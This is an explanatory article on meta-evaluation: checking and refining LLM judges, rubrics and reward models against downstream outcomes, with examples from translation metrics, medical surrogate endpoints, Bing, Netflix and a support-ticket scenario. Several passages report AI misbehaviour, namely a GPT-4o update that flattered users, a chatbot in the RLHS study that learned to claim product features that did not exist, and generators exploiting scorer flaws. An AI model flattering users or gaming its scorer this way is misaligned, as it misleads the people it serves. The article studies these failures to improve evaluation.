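# Meta-evaluation: using downstream outcomes to refine the scoring functions that judge AI-generated work

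## What a scorer is and what it means to refine it

Meta-evaluation is the evaluation of an evaluation. In artificial intelligence (AI), it usually means checking an automatic scorer, a program that grades AI-generated work such as a customer-service reply, an advertisement or a code change, often before anyone has read it. Companies use these grades to choose between models, hold back bad work and train new models, so errors in the scorer affect all three. Researchers have mostly checked scorers by comparing their grades with human raters' opinions. A less common method is to compare the grades with what happened after someone used the work, such as whether a customer bought something or a support ticket stayed closed, and to change the scorer where the two disagree.

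The *generator* is the system that produces the work, and an *output* is one piece of that work. An *outcome* is something a firm measures after an output goes into use. The *intent* is what the scorer's owners want good work to achieve, whether or not anyone measures it. Most of the difficulty in the subject comes from the gap between outcome and intent.

### Kinds of scorer

A scorer is any function that grades an output. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "evaluator" in nearly the same sense, though its definition also includes human raters. Four kinds of automatic scorer matter most here.

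A *test suite* runs the output and checks the results. When a coding system proposes a change, the project's tests run against it, and the score is the share of tests that pass. Chen, Wang and Qu rank this kind of evidence as more reliable than learned judges, but add that code can pass its tests and still be wrong.

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, often with weights. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for sales conversations on a Chinese matchmaking platform. It has seven criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, including how fully the agent finds out what the customer needs (20% of the total) and how well it handles objections (15%).

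On that platform, the rubric is applied by an *LLM judge*, a large language model instructed to grade outputs. LLM judges can also work without a weighted list. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes separate judges at Meta that each answer one yes-or-no question about a conversation, such as whether the agent made something up, and give written reasoning.

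A *reward model* learns from comparisons or results to predict how good an output is. A developer might show people pairs of replies to the same question, record which reply they prefer, and train a model to give that reply the higher score. Developers often then use the score as the training signal for a generator.

How to refine a scorer depends on its type. Anyone who can write can edit a rubric, and an engineer can add a missing test in an afternoon. Refining an LLM judge means changing its instructions or its underlying model, and the side effects are harder to predict. A reward model needs new data and another round of training.

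### Notation and a running example

Let *x* be the input and *a* the generator's output. *S*(*x*, *a*) is the score, *Y* is the outcome, and *V*(*x*, *a*) is the intended value, the degree to which the output achieves the intent. A firm can easily compute *S* for any output. It observes *Y* later, and only for outputs that somebody used. *V* is what the owners care about, but they rarely observe it, though a careful investigation might recover it for a few cases.

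Suppose a firm's AI writes replies to support tickets. The input *x* is the customer's message and *a* is the reply. An LLM judge grades each reply from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, warmth and brevity, and *S* is initially the average of the four grades. *Y* equals 1 if the customer does not reopen the ticket within 14 days and 0 otherwise. The intent is for the reply to solve the customer's problem and be truthful.

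*Y* and *V* will often agree in this example, which is why a firm would pick such an outcome. But a customer whose problem is solved may reopen the ticket to ask about something else, so that *Y* is 0 although *V* is high. *Y* can also be 1 when *V* is low, either because the customer gives up and leaves or because the customer is falsely assured that a refund will arrive within three weeks and waits past day 14.

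*S* has a weakness too, because it may lack the facts needed to judge accuracy. Luo and Gao point out that a sentence such as "we ship to that address in three days" may be true for one merchant and false for another, and that an evaluator may not know which case applies. Unless the support judge has access to the firm's policies, its accuracy grade measures little more than plausibility.

### Three loops

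*Output refinement* holds *S* fixed and changes *a*, or changes the generator so that its future outputs score higher. For example, the judge scores a draft reply 2 for completeness, the generator adds the missing step, and the score goes up. Training a generator against a reward model is the same process on a larger scale.

*Scorer refinement* changes *S* using *Y*. The firm gathers past tickets with their replies, grades and outcomes. If it finds, for example, that the brevity grade is unrelated to whether customers come back, it lowers that grade's weight. A milder step is to add a *calibration map*, a function *f* that converts a raw score into an expected outcome without changing the scorer. If 85% of tickets with a score near 4.2 stay closed, then *f*(4.2) = 0.85.

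A firm can also run both loops at once, just as some systems revise the generator and scorer together. Chen, Wang and Qu make a similar distinction the main one in their survey. They describe improvement against a fixed external evaluator as convergent and measurable, but call improvement that also rewrites the criteria, with no fixed external anchor, "divergent in principle".

The asymmetry arises because a fixed *S* applies the same standard every week. If replies get worse in a way the judge can detect, they receive lower grades and the firm sees the average fall. This protection is incomplete, since a generator can learn to exploit the judge's flaws. But once the firm starts revising *S*, a revision can make the scorer worse and still raise the scores.

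One reply is wrong but charming, and scores 2 for accuracy, 3 for completeness, 5 for warmth and 5 for brevity. Another is correct but dry and long, and scores 5, 5, 3 and 2. With equal weights, both average 3.75. The firm then changes the weights to 10% each for accuracy and completeness and 40% each for warmth and brevity. The wrong reply rises to 4.5 and the correct one drops to 3.0. If most of the firm's replies resemble the wrong one, the average score rises on the day of the revision although no reply has changed.

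This can happen even when everyone is careful. If customers who receive charming, wrong replies tend not to reopen their tickets, the outcome data will favour these weights, and the new *S* will predict *Y* better than the old one did. The two numbers the firm watches, the average score and the fit to outcomes, then improve while the scorer moves away from *V*. *Drift* is a growing gap of this kind between what a scorer rewards and the intent it was built to serve. Goodhart's law is the general warning that a measure used as a target tends to stop being a good measure. It applies twice here, because the generator is optimised for *S* and *S* is fitted to *Y*.

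A poor scorer can go unnoticed for a long time. Luo and Gao report that a panel of judges at Meta had been in production for more than a year before its first audit against independent human auditors. They measured the panel by its net detection rate, which is the share of real defects that the judges flag minus the share of sound conversations that they flag by mistake. A rate of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For failures where the agent could have answered but did not, the panel's rate was −0.022, even though every check on the individual components had looked acceptable.

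A low net detection rate also undermines the protection a fixed scorer is supposed to give. If the judges' error rates stay stable, the measured change in failures equals the true change multiplied by the net detection rate. At a rate of 0.5, a rise of ten percentage points in real failures shows up as five, and at zero it doesn't show up. The Meta panel reached 0.550 by the last reported audit, after repeated revisions. The panel was judged against human auditors rather than outcomes, so the figures establish only that a scorer in use can be uninformative for a long time without anyone noticing.

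Chen, Wang and Qu use the term "frame lock-in" for a related failure, in which a loop runs stably and honestly towards an objective that is no longer worth pursuing. They argue that other failures show up in quantities the loop already tracks, but that detecting this one requires judging the loop by something other than its own criteria. They concede that the evidence for frame lock-in is scattered.

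Changing generator and scorer together adds a bookkeeping problem. Let *S*₀ and *S*₁ be the old and new scorers and *a*₀ and *a*₁ the old and new replies to the same messages. The change in the average score splits into two parts:

*S*₁(*a*₁) − *S*₀(*a*₀) = [*S*₀(*a*₁) − *S*₀(*a*₀)] + [*S*₁(*a*₁) − *S*₀(*a*₁)]

The first bracket is the change in the old scorer's grades from the old replies to the new ones, and the second is the difference between the two scorers' grades on the same replies. Suppose the reported average rises from 3.6 to 4.1. If the old scorer gives the new replies 3.5, the change in replies lowered the average by 0.1 and the change in scorer raised it by 0.6. Without grading the new replies with the old scorer, the firm would probably announce an improvement of half a point.

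The firm needs an *anchor set* to settle which scorer is right, because the split does not do so. An anchor set is a fixed set of outputs with trusted labels, kept out of both loops, on which the firm compares versions of the scorer. Luo and Gao describe one at Meta, where engineers test each new release of the judges on a static set with labels that experts agree on.

### From programme evaluation to machine translation

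Michael Scriven, a theorist of evaluation, published his first article on meta-evaluation in 1969. Scriven (2009), in *Meta-Evaluation Revisited*, recalls that he had invented the term somewhat earlier in a report to the Urban Institute, an American research organisation that had commissioned evaluations of several housing projects and found that it could not compare them. Stufflebeam (1974), in *Meta-Evaluation*, adopted the term and set out eleven criteria for judging an evaluation, covering its technical soundness, its usefulness to an audience and its cost. He also distinguished summative meta-evaluation, which assesses a finished evaluation, from formative meta-evaluation, which improves one still in progress, as scorer refinement does.

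Both men were writing about human evaluators, but Scriven's warning about line-by-line reviews applies directly to AI scorers too. A reviewer who works this way, he says, may correct many small faults and miss that the evaluator looked at entirely the wrong thing, such as the process instead of the outcome. A firm could likewise spend months making its AI judge's warmth grades match those of human raters and never ask whether warmth belongs in the rubric.

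By 2007 researchers in machine translation were using the word for a narrower, statistical exercise. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, collected more than 81,000 human judgments of translations and ranked the competing systems by them. They then ranked the same systems by each of eleven automatic metrics, and compared the orders with Spearman's rank correlation,

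ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d*ᵢ is the difference between system *i*'s two ranks and *n* is the number of systems. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. For translation into English, Bleu, the standard metric of the time, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference version, averaged 0.671. Three less common metrics did better, the best of them at 0.789, though nobody tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

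The choice of metric affected which systems ranked first. Entries from the company SYSTRAN came top in 32% of the human rankings and 2% of the automatic ones. Callison-Burch and colleagues declared the human judgments authoritative in such conflicts, even though their raters agreed only weakly when they graded fluency and adequacy on five-point scales (kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.250 for fluency and 0.226 for adequacy).

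Later work still treated human judgment as the gold standard but used more data. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) assembled 2.3 million sentence-level human judgments covering 4,380 translation systems. LLM judges are also typically evaluated by comparison with human judgments, according to *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026). *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to reporting on LLM judges, lists correlation with human judgment among the popular methods, along with performance on a later task when developers use the scores for training.

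### Outcomes in place of ratings

Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues (2022), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics*, tested translation metrics against another standard, the success of a later task. They fed machine translations into a second program that did a task such as answering a question or tracking what a user wants from a booking system. A request for Jamaican food in Cambridge, for instance, could be mistranslated as a question about a meal in Jamaica, sending the search to the wrong country. They kept only the examples that the second program handled correctly in its own language, so they could attribute any failure to the translation. Then they checked whether nine metrics had given low scores to the translations that caused failures. On a correlation scale from −1 to 1, no metric exceeded 0.27 on any of the three tasks, which they class as negligible. Metrics were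 already known to be weaker on single sentences, which this study tested, than in comparisons of whole systems, but a support judge also grades single outputs.

*Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems* (2024) judges metrics against the release history of a commercial translation system. A good metric should prefer the output of newer versions, assuming the company's internal tests confirmed that each version was an improvement. This design still relies on human judgment, but indirectly, through those tests.

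Chen, Liu and colleagues argue that the main methods of evaluating conversational AI, from word-overlap metrics to LLM judges and public voting, all rest on human preference, and that hardly anyone has checked whether the preferred conversations produce better results. They call the missing property *criterion validity*, a term from psychometrics for how well a measure predicts an external result that matters. In their own test of 60 sales conversations by human agents, the grade for remembering what the customer had said earlier, a quality raters would naturally reward, showed almost no association with purchases (ρ = 0.018). The sample is small and comes from one platform.

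Replacing ratings with outcomes changes the evidence in several ways. The translation raters of 2007 saw up to five versions of the same sentence side by side, but a customer receives only one reply, so the firm never learns what the other drafts would have led to. A rating concerns only the reply, while whether a ticket is reopened also depends on the customer's temper, the state of the product and whatever else happened in those 14 days. One ticket therefore shows very little, and the firm has to average over many. Outcomes are also less detailed than ratings can be. A rater can report that a reply was accurate but incomplete, but the firm can't tell from a reopened ticket which criterion the judge misgraded.

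The two standards overlap. A satisfaction survey after a support reply, for example, is an outcome by the definition used here, but it is also an opinion. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) groups user satisfaction, expert judgment and business measures together as expensive targets, for which an LLM judge's grades are a cheap substitute.

Neither standard is the same as *V*, since raters can prefer replies that help nobody and misleading replies can score well on outcomes. In the support example, the two standards cover different halves of the intent. The customer knows whether the problem went away, while a rater can only guess, so the reopened ticket is better evidence on that point, even though it is noisy. But the customer often cannot tell whether the reply was true, so an auditor with the firm's policies at hand remains the better source for that.

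## Choosing which outcome to learn from

A firm with a support AI could record many outcomes of each reply, from a thumbs-up to the customer renewing their contract a year later. How much a scorer can learn from an outcome depends on five properties. The outcome should closely reflect what the firm wants the AI to achieve, and depend more on the quality of the output than on everything else that happens to the customer. It should arrive while the firm can still use it, and often enough for random variation to average out. It should also be hard to improve without helping the customer, because a generator trained on the scorer will improve it by whatever means work.

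The table applies these tests to four candidates. The entries are rough judgments for a firm that sells software subscriptions, and another firm might fill in some cells differently.

| Outcome | Closeness to the intent | Sensitivity to the reply | Delay | Volume | Ways to move it without helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Weak: the customer hasn't yet tried the advice | High | Minutes | Moderate: most customers don't click | Flattery, confident promises |
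| Reopened ticket | Fair, but misses customers who give up | Fair | 14 days | High: every ticket counts | False reassurance, a hidden "reopen" button |
| Refund | Mixed: sometimes a refund is the right answer | Low: mostly reflects the product | Days to weeks | Low | Making refunds hard to get |
| Renewal after a year | Close on usefulness, weaker on truthfulness | Very low: one reply in a whole year | A year | One per customer per year | Discounts, obstacles to cancelling |

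Sensitivity largely determines how much data the firm needs. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment comparing two generators needs about 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² customers per generator to detect a difference *d* in an outcome with base rate *p*. If customers reopen 20% of tickets and better replies would cut that by two percentage points, the firm needs 6,400 customers per generator. If the same replies would raise a 70% renewal rate by 0.2 points, it needs 840,000 customers per generator and has to wait a year for the results.

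Reopened tickets are therefore the natural choice for routine learning, with renewals as an occasional check. Thumbs-ups arrive faster and can be informative (with some chatbots, a love reaction predicts whether the user will return). But responses can easily get them by pleasing people. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and thumbs-up data used in training may have helped cause the flattery.

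### The Bing bug

Even an outcome that executives care about can improve when the work gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) describes an experiment at Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Bing's top-level goals at the time included its share of all searches and its revenue per search. In the experiment, distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Users had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results had become less relevant by comparison.

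Kohavi and colleagues expected such gains to fade as users left for competitors. A later Bing experiment supports this prediction, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which records a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. When Bing deliberately made its results less relevant, users at first put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually came back less often.

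To find a better target, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

An experiment can't change the first factor, the number of users, because the experimenters decide how many go into each group. The third, queries per session, is ambiguous, since more queries may mean that users are struggling and fewer may mean that they have given up. The factor to raise is the second, sessions per user, on the reasoning that satisfied users return. Bing made it a key part of its *overall evaluation criterion*, the measure a company uses to decide whether an experiment has succeeded. Revenue could still count, as long as it didn't rise at the expense of sessions per user.

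The same exercise exposes a weakness in the support example. Tickets resolved per month equals customers × tickets per customer × the share of tickets that stay closed. If a reply solves half a problem and the customer opens a new ticket for the other half, the number of tickets per customer rises and the original ticket still counts as closed. A firm that uses reopened tickets as an outcome should also count new tickets from the same customer about the same problem.

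### Surrogate endpoints and the surrogate paradox

Medical researchers have faced this choice for decades, with more at stake. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that stands in for the result they care about because it comes sooner or costs less, such as the growth of a tumour in place of death from cancer. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a good one, which *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for assessing surrogates, sets out. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. In practice this requires that the surrogate predict the true endpoint and that it capture the whole of the treatment's effect. If *T* is the treatment, *Z* the surrogate and *Y* the true endpoint, the second requirement is

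P(*Y* | *Z*, *T*) = P(*Y* | *Z*).

If a researcher already knows the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve the prediction of the outcome. Reopened tickets would fail this test as a surrogate for renewal if customers whose tickets stayed closed renewed less often under the new generator than under the old one. That could happen if the new generator closes tickets by making promises the firm does not keep.

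The usual check is to regress *Y* on *Z* and *T* and see whether the coefficient on *T* falls to zero. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, explain why this can mislead even in a randomised trial. Randomisation balances the patients before treatment, but the surrogate comes after treatment, so a third factor such as general health may influence both the surrogate and the true endpoint. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

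The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested a surrogate that doctors had good reason to trust. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were associated with a higher risk of death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed them. According to a copy of the trial record, Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. Doctors first gave the drugs openly to find out who responded, then randomly assigned only the responders to a drug or a placebo, double-blind. In April 1989 the investigators stopped both drugs because too many patients on them were dying.

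NEJM Journal Watch reports a final count, after an average of ten months, of 63 deaths among 755 patients on either drug (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia caused two-thirds of the deaths. The trial had admitted only patients who had responded to the drugs, so the drugs had already improved the surrogate measure in the patients they went on to harm.

*Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes another case like CAST. In a trial for severe sepsis, the drug 546C88 helped more patients out of shock within 72 hours but raised the death rate.

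Chen, Geng and Jia named this pattern the *surrogate paradox* in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007). A treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better true endpoint, yet the treatment makes the true endpoint worse. They showed that the paradox can occur even when a surrogate meets the formal criteria statisticians had previously proposed.

Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three ways it can arise. The treatment may cause harm without acting through the surrogate. A third factor may drive both the surrogate and the true endpoint, so that changing one has little effect on the other. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate in some people while the true endpoint depends on the surrogate in others.

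The last of these is the least intuitive. Suppose a new generator writes shorter replies to 100 customers. Forty have simple questions and would have reopened their tickets after getting lost in a long reply. Now they don't, but they would have renewed either way. Another ten have hard problems that long replies would have solved. They now reopen their tickets and cancel. On balance, thirty more tickets stay closed, but the firm loses ten renewals. This happens even though the data are sound and solving a customer's problem never reduces the chance of renewal.

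Landesberg and Narayan apply the idea to the grades of LLM judges. They point out that sycophantic replies can earn high grades while giving users little of value. They also note that a grade, unlike a medical surrogate, is a parallel measurement of the reply and not a step toward the outcome. Raising the grade does nothing by itself for the user, whereas suppressing irregular heartbeats might in principle have saved lives.

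### Combining early signals into a surrogate index

A single early signal misses much of what a reply does, so economists have tried combining several into a *surrogate index*, which estimates the effect of a change on a late outcome before that outcome is known. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang described it in a 2019 working paper, which the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2026.

Suppose the support firm has a new generator and wants to know within a month whether it will raise renewals. The firm already has both early signals and renewals for last year's customers. From these data it estimates *h*(*z*, *x*), the renewal rate among customers with early signals *z* and with characteristics *x* that the firm knew before replying. It then assigns new customers at random to the old or the new generator, waits only for their early signals, and uses *h* to predict each customer's chance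 of renewing. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated effect on renewals.

Here is the calculation with invented figures and two signals, leaving *x* aside:

| Ticket | Refund request | Renewal rate last year | Share of customers, old generator | Share of customers, new generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed closed | No | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Reopened | No | 60% | 20% | 12% |
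| Stayed closed | Yes | 40% | 5% | 8% |
| Reopened | Yes | 20% | 5% | 5% |

Weighting the renewal rates by the shares gives 71.0% for the old generator and 71.4% for the new one. Reopened tickets fell from 25% to 17%, but refund requests rose from 10% to 13%, which cancelled out most of the improvement.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states three assumptions that the estimate depends on. The first is that assignment to the old or new generator is as good as random, which holds by design in an experiment. The second is Prentice's requirement, applied to the whole set of signals. Once *z* and *x* are known, knowing which generator was used must not help predict renewal. Adding signals makes this more plausible, because fewer of the generator's effects on renewal can bypass them all. The third is that customers with the same signals and characteristics renew at the same rate in the experiment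 as they did last year. A change in the refund policy between the two periods would break this assumption.

Most trouble comes from the second assumption. Loyal customers may both complain less and renew more, in which case the historical data exaggerate the effect of closing a ticket. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden causes of this kind make the index overestimate long-term effects, and that a change can raise short-term engagement while lowering retention. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment in which Pandora, a music service, varied the number of advertisements. Researchers there compared the results with estimates from a range of observational methods and found that the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

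Tests of the index in business have been more encouraging. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers compared the index with actual 18-month revenue once it was known. After the first month of data, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the treatment's effect. A policy for choosing whom to treat based directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the test comparing the index-based policy with one learned from the true outcome had little statistical power.

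Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, studied 200 experiments at Netflix. They used a simple index, based on the first 14 days of a metric, to estimate the effect on that same metric at day 63. The 14-day and 63-day conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but the index detected a smaller share of the changes that were clear successes at day 63, with reported recall of 79% and 65%. Overall agreement is easier to reach when many experiments show no clear effect at either date, so recall is more informative for a firm looking for improvements.

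### When early and late effects disagree

Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought short-term effects rarely have the opposite sign from long-term ones. They also thought it hard to find a better proxy for a long-term metric than the same metric measured early, as in the Netflix study. This helps less with renewals, because when customers decide once a year there is no early renewal rate to measure. Participants noted the same difficulty with travel bookings.

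The exceptions matter more for scorers than their rarity suggests, because participants identified changes to content-quality signals as one of the three types. Facebook removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures, with impressions up about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had overtaken the comparison group's. A firm that refines a scorer is changing a quality signal, so it should expect early outcomes to be misleading more often than they are for an ordinary product change.

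Participants agreed that a firm can't validate a surrogate index without running some long experiments. The support firm could keep a random group of customers on the old generator for a year and compare actual renewals with the index's prediction. One such comparison would be useful, but it would not be enough to build an index.

### Learning a proxy from past experiments

A company that has run many experiments can use them to choose its early metrics, or *proxies*, by checking how well the effects on each proxy track the effects on the late outcome across experiments. The workshop participants preferred this to learning from historical customer data, because differences between loyal and disloyal customers distort experimental results less. But few companies have enough long-running experiments, and learning the proxies' weights from experiments alone takes at least as many experiments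 as there are proxies.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, developed a method at Google. They define the quality *q* of a proxy as the correlation between its *measured* effect in a new experiment and the *true* effect on the late outcome:

*q* = *r* / √(1 + *σ*²/*τ*²)

Here *r* is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effects on the proxy and on the late outcome. The noise in the measured effect is *σ*², which shrinks as the experiment grows, and *τ*² is the variance of the proxy's true effects across experiments. The formula combines two of the tests in the first table. The correlation *r* measures closeness to the late outcome, not to the intent, and the ratio *σ*²/*τ*² measures insensitivity.

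The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose refunds have *r* = 0.9 but are rare, so that *σ*²/*τ*² is 8 in a small experiment, while reopened tickets have *r* = 0.5 and a ratio of 0.56. Refunds then score 0.30 and reopened tickets 0.40. With 100 times as many customers, both ratios are 100 times smaller, and refunds score higher, at 0.87 compared with 0.50 for reopened tickets.

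Estimating *r* is difficult. Correlating the measured effects from past experiments overestimates it, because the same users produce both measurements. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both metrics rise whatever the treatment did. In a simulation by Tripuraneni and colleagues, the correlation is 0.2 between the true effects and 0.7 between the noise in the two measurements. With the variances they chose, the measured effects would have a correlation of about 0.53.

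To remove this error, they assume that the true effects in all the experiments come from one normal distribution, and that each measured effect is the true effect plus noise of known size. Fitting this model to past experiments recovers the correlation between the true effects. They then choose the weighted combination of proxies with the highest *q*. This is mathematically the same as choosing the investment portfolio with the best return for its risk. Two proxies that carry the same information won't both receive large weights.

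They tried the method on 307 experiments from a recommendation system, using three proxies that experts had picked. On experiments held out from the fitting, the combination had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method with fixed weights and 0.258 for the best single proxy. This is an improvement, but 0.302 is still low. If effects are normally distributed around zero, the measured and true effects have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*q*)/π, which is about 60% when *q* is 0.302. Many of the true effects were probably tiny, so a wrong sign would often matter little.

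When an experiment is large enough to detect effects on the late outcome directly, a company can use both that outcome and a proxy. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) derives a weighted average of the two that gives a better proxy more weight. He adds that a company with an excellent proxy should run more experiments and make them smaller.

All of this assumes that the next experiment resembles the previous ones. A workshop participant gave the example of a platform that finds that changes which bring users back on day 7 also bring them back on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. The day-7 figure rises, but that no longer implies a rise on day 60. Training a generator on a newly fitted scorer carries the same risk, because training may move the proxy in ways that no past experiment did.

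### Asking after the consequences

A firm can also keep using ratings but ask for them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that people who rate advice immediately are partly predicting how it will turn out, and that the advice can distort their prediction. Their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows raters a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. The simulator need not be perfect, because the chatbot can't gain by influencing its errors as long as the simulator doesn't see the conversation.

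Researchers trained small language models to advise shoppers, diners and students choosing courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products and the shopper could not. A larger language model played the shopper, chose a product or none, and then said which of two conversations it preferred. One chatbot was trained on preferences given immediately after the choice, and the other on preferences given after the shopper learned how the choice had turned out, for example whether the television really had the 8K resolution the shopper needed. Each task used 10,000 such comparisons for training.

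Liang and colleagues scored each choice separately for its true value to the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid. Satisfaction and true value both rose during training with hindsight feedback. Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose but true value fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim features that the products lacked.

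The researchers then recruited 200 people online to use the two kinds of chatbot in ten shopping scenarios. At the moment of decision, the ratings were almost identical, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. After buyers found out whether their product met the requirement, the first chatbot's rating dropped to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The first chatbot also had a lower average true value (−0.16 against 0.43) and a higher regret rate (64% against 23%), based on whether buyers wanted to return the product.

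However, the training feedback came from a language model. The participants were also shopping to meet requirements the researchers had assigned, so a single fact determined whether the advice was good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulation. The support firm could instead learn from real consequences by asking for the thumbs-up on day 22, when a customer who was promised a refund within three weeks knows whether it came. It would get fewer answers than at the end of the chat, and it would still miss false replies that customers never discover.

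## Collecting outcomes that can be traced to the outputs

The support firm chose reopened tickets as its outcome, so it has to connect each one with the reply the customer received and the grade the judge gave that reply. The outcome can take 14 days to arrive, and by then the firm may have changed the generator, the judge or the policy pages they read. It therefore needs to save most of the record when it sends the reply, under a ticket number, so it can add the outcome later.

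| What to record | Support example | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The message, plus the account details and policy pages the generator read | Database entries change |
| Output | The draft, and the reply as sent | A human agent may have edited it |
| Generator version | Model, instructions and settings | Different versions need separate analysis |
| Scorer version | The judge's model, rubric and exact prompt | Small changes in wording alter grades |
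| Score | All four grades, for blocked drafts too | Shows how strictly the judge filtered |
| Chance of being shown | 1 for a reply the firm always sends, 0.05 for one it sends one time in 20 | Gives the weight of each case |
| Outcome and date | Reopened on day 6, or still closed on day 14 | Separates successes from unfinished cases |

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that keeps a log of this kind for automated decisions, such as which news story to show a reader. Simpler logs had caused errors. Some stored a pointer to a database entry instead of its contents, and another program had updated the entry by the time it was used for training. On the news site MSN, editors sometimes locked a story in place, and a typical log would record their story but not the algorithm's choice. The support firm would make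 a similar mistake if its log attached the judge's grade for a draft to a human agent's rewrite of it.

The firm needs to store the grade it used to decide whether to send the reply, because running the LLM judge again later may produce a different one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) puts the 95% margin of error of a single grade at ±1.2 points on a ten-point scale, and finds that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict 25% of the time.

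Advertisers should also record how often each person has already seen a text. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese search company Baidu, describes "text fatigue", in which repeatedly showing someone the same advertisement lowers the rates of clicks and purchases. If the log lacks this count, a scorer fitted to the log could give a good text a low score because people had seen it too often.

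### Why ordinary logs mislead

Even with a complete log, the firm can draw the wrong conclusion about a scorer. Suppose half its tickets are easy (forgotten passwords) and half are hard (billing disputes). The judge tends to give high grades to replies on easy tickets, where there is less to get wrong. Within each type, however, its grades are unrelated to whether the ticket stays closed.

| | High-scored replies that closed the ticket | Low-scored replies that closed the ticket |
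|---|---|---|
| Easy tickets | 360 of 400 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Hard tickets | 60 of 100 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| All tickets | 420 of 500 (84%) | 330 of 500 (66%) |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that the judge gives higher scores to more helpful replies, when it only gives higher scores to replies on easy tickets. This is *confounding*, where a third factor, here the difficulty of the ticket, influences both the score and the outcome. If the firm has recorded the type of ticket, it can compare replies to tickets of the same type, but it won't have recorded everything that matters, such as the customer's patience.

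The same problem affects comparisons between generators when users choose between them. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of programmers who use a particular coding assistant for difficult projects, where any assistant's code is more likely to fail. A larger log would have the same bias.

Random assignment removes the confounding. The generator writes two drafts for each ticket, the judge grades both, and the firm tosses a coin to decide which one to send. The firm then compares tickets that received the higher-graded draft with those that received the lower-graded one. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on difficulty or patience, both groups contain about the same mix of customers. In the example above, about 75% of tickets would stay closed in each group, and the firm would learn that the grades don't help it choose between drafts.

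The firm has to compare drafts for the same ticket. If it tossed the coin but then correlated raw scores with outcomes across all tickets, easy tickets would still have both higher scores and better outcomes. Facebook has used a related approach, comparing different texts for the same advertisement.

### Outcomes the firm never sees

The coin toss tests only drafts that the firm is willing to send. Suppose the judge blocks every reply with an average grade below 3 and passes those tickets to a human agent. The firm then observes *Y* only for replies with *S* ≥ 3 and never finds out what the blocked replies would have achieved. This is the *selective labels* problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes it to using data from the same decision process that the new system is supposed to improve. The standard example is bail, where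 a court learns whether a defendant would reoffend only if it releases them.

As a result, the firm sees only one of the judge's two kinds of error. It learns when the judge passes a bad reply, because the customer reopens the ticket. But when the judge blocks a good reply, a human agent solves the problem instead and the log shows only a satisfied customer, so a judge that blocks too many good replies can look excellent.

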